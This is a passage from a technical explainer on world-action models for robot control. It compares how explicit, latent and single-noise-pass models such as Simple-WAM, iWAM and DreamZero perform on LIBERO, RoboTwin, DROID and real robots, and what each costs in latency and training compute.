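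| Test on LIBERO | Explicit WAM | Latent WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The explicit and latent WAMs score within a point of each other on familiar tasks, but the latent WAM does worse on every other test. The gap is by far the largest on tasks the robot has seen only on video. A likely reason is that such video teaches the network to predict what the new task looks like. An explicit WAM's action network can use these predictions because it has already learned to turn predicted futures into movements, whereas a latent WAM's action network does not take them as input.

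With only five demonstrations per task, the explicit WAM succeeded 91.5% of the time and the latent WAM 78.2%, compared with 87.5% for the VLA π0.5, which had the advantage of robot pretraining. On RoboTwin 2.0, with ten demonstrations per task, the explicit WAM succeeded 35.0% of the time, π0.5 33.9% and the latent WAM 4.8%. But LingBot-VA, an explicit WAM with robot pretraining, reached only 3.9% there, so generating the future doesn't guarantee that a policy can learn from few examples.

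### A future made of noise

The explicit WAM normally refines the future in ten steps. To test how much of that future it needs, Zhou and colleagues then stopped the video network after fewer steps, without retraining the model, and had the action network reuse the last features for the rest of the chunk. If the video network stops after a single pass, the future slots have held only random noise.

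On LIBERO-Spatial, the only suite in this test, that single pass beat the latent WAM by 26.4 points in changed scenes, 8.2 with ten demonstrations, 13.4 on new tasks without data and 89.8 on new tasks with video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points on any of these tests and slightly worsened results in changed scenes.

To remove noise from a future slot, the video network has to estimate what belongs there. It bases this estimate on the current frame and the instruction, because the noise contains no information about the future. The action network can read the features the video network computes in the process. Extra slots alone don't have this effect. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros or learned vectors and retrained, success on tasks seen only on video fell from 97.2% to about 10%. They suggest that noise works because the video generator learned to process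 it in pretraining.

Their own model, Simple-WAM, always makes just one pass over noise, at a cost of

C_vid + K C_act

Half of the training examples use pure noise as the future, so the network trains much more on the only input it will receive in use. Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, well above the explicit WAM. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in camera or background, which can spoil a generated future but don't affect noise. With ten demonstrations per task, Simple-WAM scored 97.2%, about the same as the explicit WAM.

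On one RTX 5090 graphics card, with K = 10, a chunk took 286.9 ms for the explicit WAM, 74.7 ms for Simple-WAM and 62.0 ms for the latent WAM. The explicit WAM makes nine more video passes than Simple-WAM, so C_vid is roughly 212.2 / 9 = 23.6 ms. That leaves about 51.1 ms for Simple-WAM's ten action steps, or 5.1 ms each. Subtracting the same 51.1 ms from the latent WAM's time gives about 10.9 ms for C_cur. The action-step estimate includes any fixed overhead, such as encoding the image. In Simple-WAM, which runs the video network only once, the action network therefore takes about two thirds of the time.

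Huang and colleagues' ForeWAM also makes one pass over noise, and it reduces the remaining run time by cutting the action network from 30 layers to one. Success on LIBERO-Plus didn't fall (77.6% with one layer, 76.7% with 30), and a chunk took 88.7 ms on an A800, compared with 556.3 ms for Fast-WAM. Only latency ratios within a study mean much, because hardware and settings differ between papers. For example, Fast-WAM took 62 ms in Zhou and colleagues' measurements and 190 ms in those of its developers, Yuan and colleagues.

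Zhou and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot on four tasks, with 30 attempts at each and partial credit.

| Real-robot test | Explicit WAM | Latent WAM | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.0% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 68.3% | 25.2% | 69.2% |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 66.7% | 37.2% | 69.6% |
| One new task, no data | 3.3% | 0% | 2.2% |
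| One new task, video without actions | 68.9% | 10.0% | 87.8% |

The pattern matches the simulations. But all these results come from a video generator with 5 billion parameters and no robot pretraining, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger or pretrained models. The size of the effect also depends on the training, since in Huang and colleagues' experiments a pass over noise alone helped much less.

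### Why Fast-WAM's results can also be right

Yuan and colleagues concluded from Fast-WAM that prediction may be useful mainly as a training signal. Their results look like the top row of Zhou and colleagues' simulation table.

| Version of Fast-WAM | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No future while acting | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Refines future and actions together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Generates the future first | 98.0% | 91.3% |
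| No video training | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Computing a chunk without first generating the future cut the time from 810 ms to 190 ms and barely lowered the success rate. But these tests resembled the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes weren't really new, because 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations also had randomised scenes.

Yuan and colleagues are also right that a network could in principle learn the best action without predicting the future. But the demonstrations it learns from only cover what to do in similar scenes. In an unfamiliar scene, a generator trained on web video may still predict a sensible future, and an explicit WAM then only has to translate that future into movement. The two studies can therefore both be right. Video training helps everywhere, while access to a predicted future matters mostly in unfamiliar scenes.

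### When one pass over noise is not enough

More varied data widen the gap further. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on the DROID recordings, which come from hundreds of scenes, and tested them in new environments. A WAM that generated the future before acting succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials and 80.0% of trials on a real arm, while Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% and 13.3%. Fast-WAM often handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

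Some of that difference may come from guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the words on the generated video. The WAM that generated the future used strong guidance, and Fast-WAM has no equivalent setting. Generating the future helped much less in a separate test on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction named a different target or action from the one in training, versions whose video network was frozen during action training succeeded 23.6% of the time with a generated future and 20.4% without one.

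Kapoor and colleagues also tried a single pass over noise. It worked as well as a generated future on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded less than 3% of the time in the DROID simulations. Flow matching helps explain the difference. When the input is pure noise z₁, the network's best possible output is

u = z₁ − E[z₀ | o, l]

where z₀ is the clean future and E is the average over all futures that fit the observation o and the instruction l. The pass therefore points towards an average future. If some demonstrators go left around an obstacle and others go right, the average is a blur of both and doesn't tell the action network which way to go. In LIBERO, demonstrations of a task are much alike, so little is lost. In DROID, futures generated from random noise differed from the recorded ones by more than ten times as much as in LIBERO, though this pixel measure also reflects differences between the images.

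iWAM trains the video network to jump in both directions between a future and the noise that would generate it. During training, it finds the noise for each demonstrated future, runs one pass from that noise, and gives the resulting features to the action network, so the features and the actions belong to the same future. At run time, it starts from random noise, which selects one possible future instead of the average, and again makes only one video pass. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated DROID trials. A version with two action steps instead of eight succeeded in 91.7% of them and in 85.0% of trials on the real arm, with about a sixth of the latency of generating the future.

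Simple-WAM wouldn't necessarily fail on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues froze the video network before training the action network on noise, while Simple-WAM trains both together, so its video features can adapt to the robot's actions. Nobody seems to have tested Simple-WAM on data this varied.

### How DreamZero reached seven chunks per second

DreamZero generates video with a much larger network, and at first it needed about 5.7 seconds on one GPU to produce each chunk of 48 actions. At 30 actions per second, a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting.

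Ye and colleagues first let the robot keep moving while the network computes the next chunk. The network only has to finish before the current chunk runs out, although the robot reacts late to anything that happens in the meantime. They aimed to compute each chunk in less than about 200 ms and reached that target in several steps. The table gives the total speed-up after each step on NVIDIA's GB200, relative to the original 5.7 seconds.

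| Change | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| None (newer hardware only) | 1.1× |
| Run the passes with and without text on two GPUs | 1.8× |
| Reuse the network's output when it hardly changes between steps | 5.4× |
| Compile the code to remove overhead | 10.9× |
| Use faster attention and scheduling code | 14.8× |
| Store most numbers with 4 bits | 16.6× |
| Use DreamZero-Flash, with one refinement step instead of four | 38× |

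Each chunk then takes about 150 ms, or roughly seven new chunks per second. Meanwhile, the robot carries out four or five actions from the previous chunk. Reusing outputs reduced the number of full passes from 16 to 4, and DreamZero-Flash reduced it to one. Much of the speed therefore comes from not finishing the video, as in Simple-WAM. The rest depends partly on expensive hardware. On the older H100, the changes that Ye and colleagues report give a combined 9.6-fold speedup, to about 0.6 seconds per chunk.

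### Imagining only when necessary

A robot could also generate video of the future only at difficult moments. *Dreaming when Necessary* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaWAM, which has a small network called a router. Before each chunk, the router determines whether to generate video and whether a vision-language model should write a new instruction for the current subtask. If it selects neither, the robot just acts.

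The router learns from labelled demonstrations. Changes in the arm's movement and grip mark delicate phases such as grasping, where the router should select video, and a vision-language model confirms the boundaries between subtasks. On LIBERO's long tasks, AdaWAM succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 95.2% for Fast-WAM. AdaWAM took about as long per step but finished tasks sooner because it needed fewer attempts.

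By Zhou and colleagues' timings, a robot that imagined the future for one chunk in five would average 107 ms per chunk. The slow chunks would still take 287 ms each, and they would come during delicate movements, when a delay could do the most harm. The router also selects for delicate movements, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that access to the future matters most in unfamiliar scenes.

*GlanceWAM* (2026) avoids such delays by running prediction and control at different speeds. One process predicts about three seconds ahead and updates slowly, while another uses the latest prediction to produce actions in 48 ms. Using these predictions improved success on simulated kitchen tasks by 7.8%.

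### Computation spent in training

An agent that trains in imagination acts quickly because it did most of its computing during training. Nguyen and Lee estimate how long LED-WM trained on one H100 GPU.

| Version of Messenger | Real game steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (entities stand still) | 1 million | 6 |
| S2 and S2-dev (entities move), each | 10 million | 24 |
| S3 (some entities look identical) | 20 million | 72 |
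| MESSENGER-WM | 10 million | 24 |

LED-WM roughly matched CRL, the direct policy, on S3 with 10 million fewer steps. Nguyen and Lee don't give GPU hours for CRL, so it isn't clear how much of the 72 hours was extra computation needed to save those steps. That computation may not be worthwhile in a game that runs quickly on a computer. But a robot that takes one step per second would need 116 days to take 10 million steps, much longer than three days on a GPU.

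Adapting to a new manual can require more computation. Nguyen and Lee's further training on an unseen game used 60 newly simulated games for each of its 2,000 updates, for a total of 120,000 games, or up to 3.8 million steps. This produced the small gains described earlier.

Training a policy in advance still takes less computation than search if the agent acts often enough. In the earlier example, search took 4 seconds per move. LED-WM needed 24 GPU hours for S2, enough time for search on the same GPU to make 21,600 moves, or play 675 games of 32 moves each. The break-even point would come sooner than that, because part of the 24 hours went into training the world model, which a searching agent also needs.
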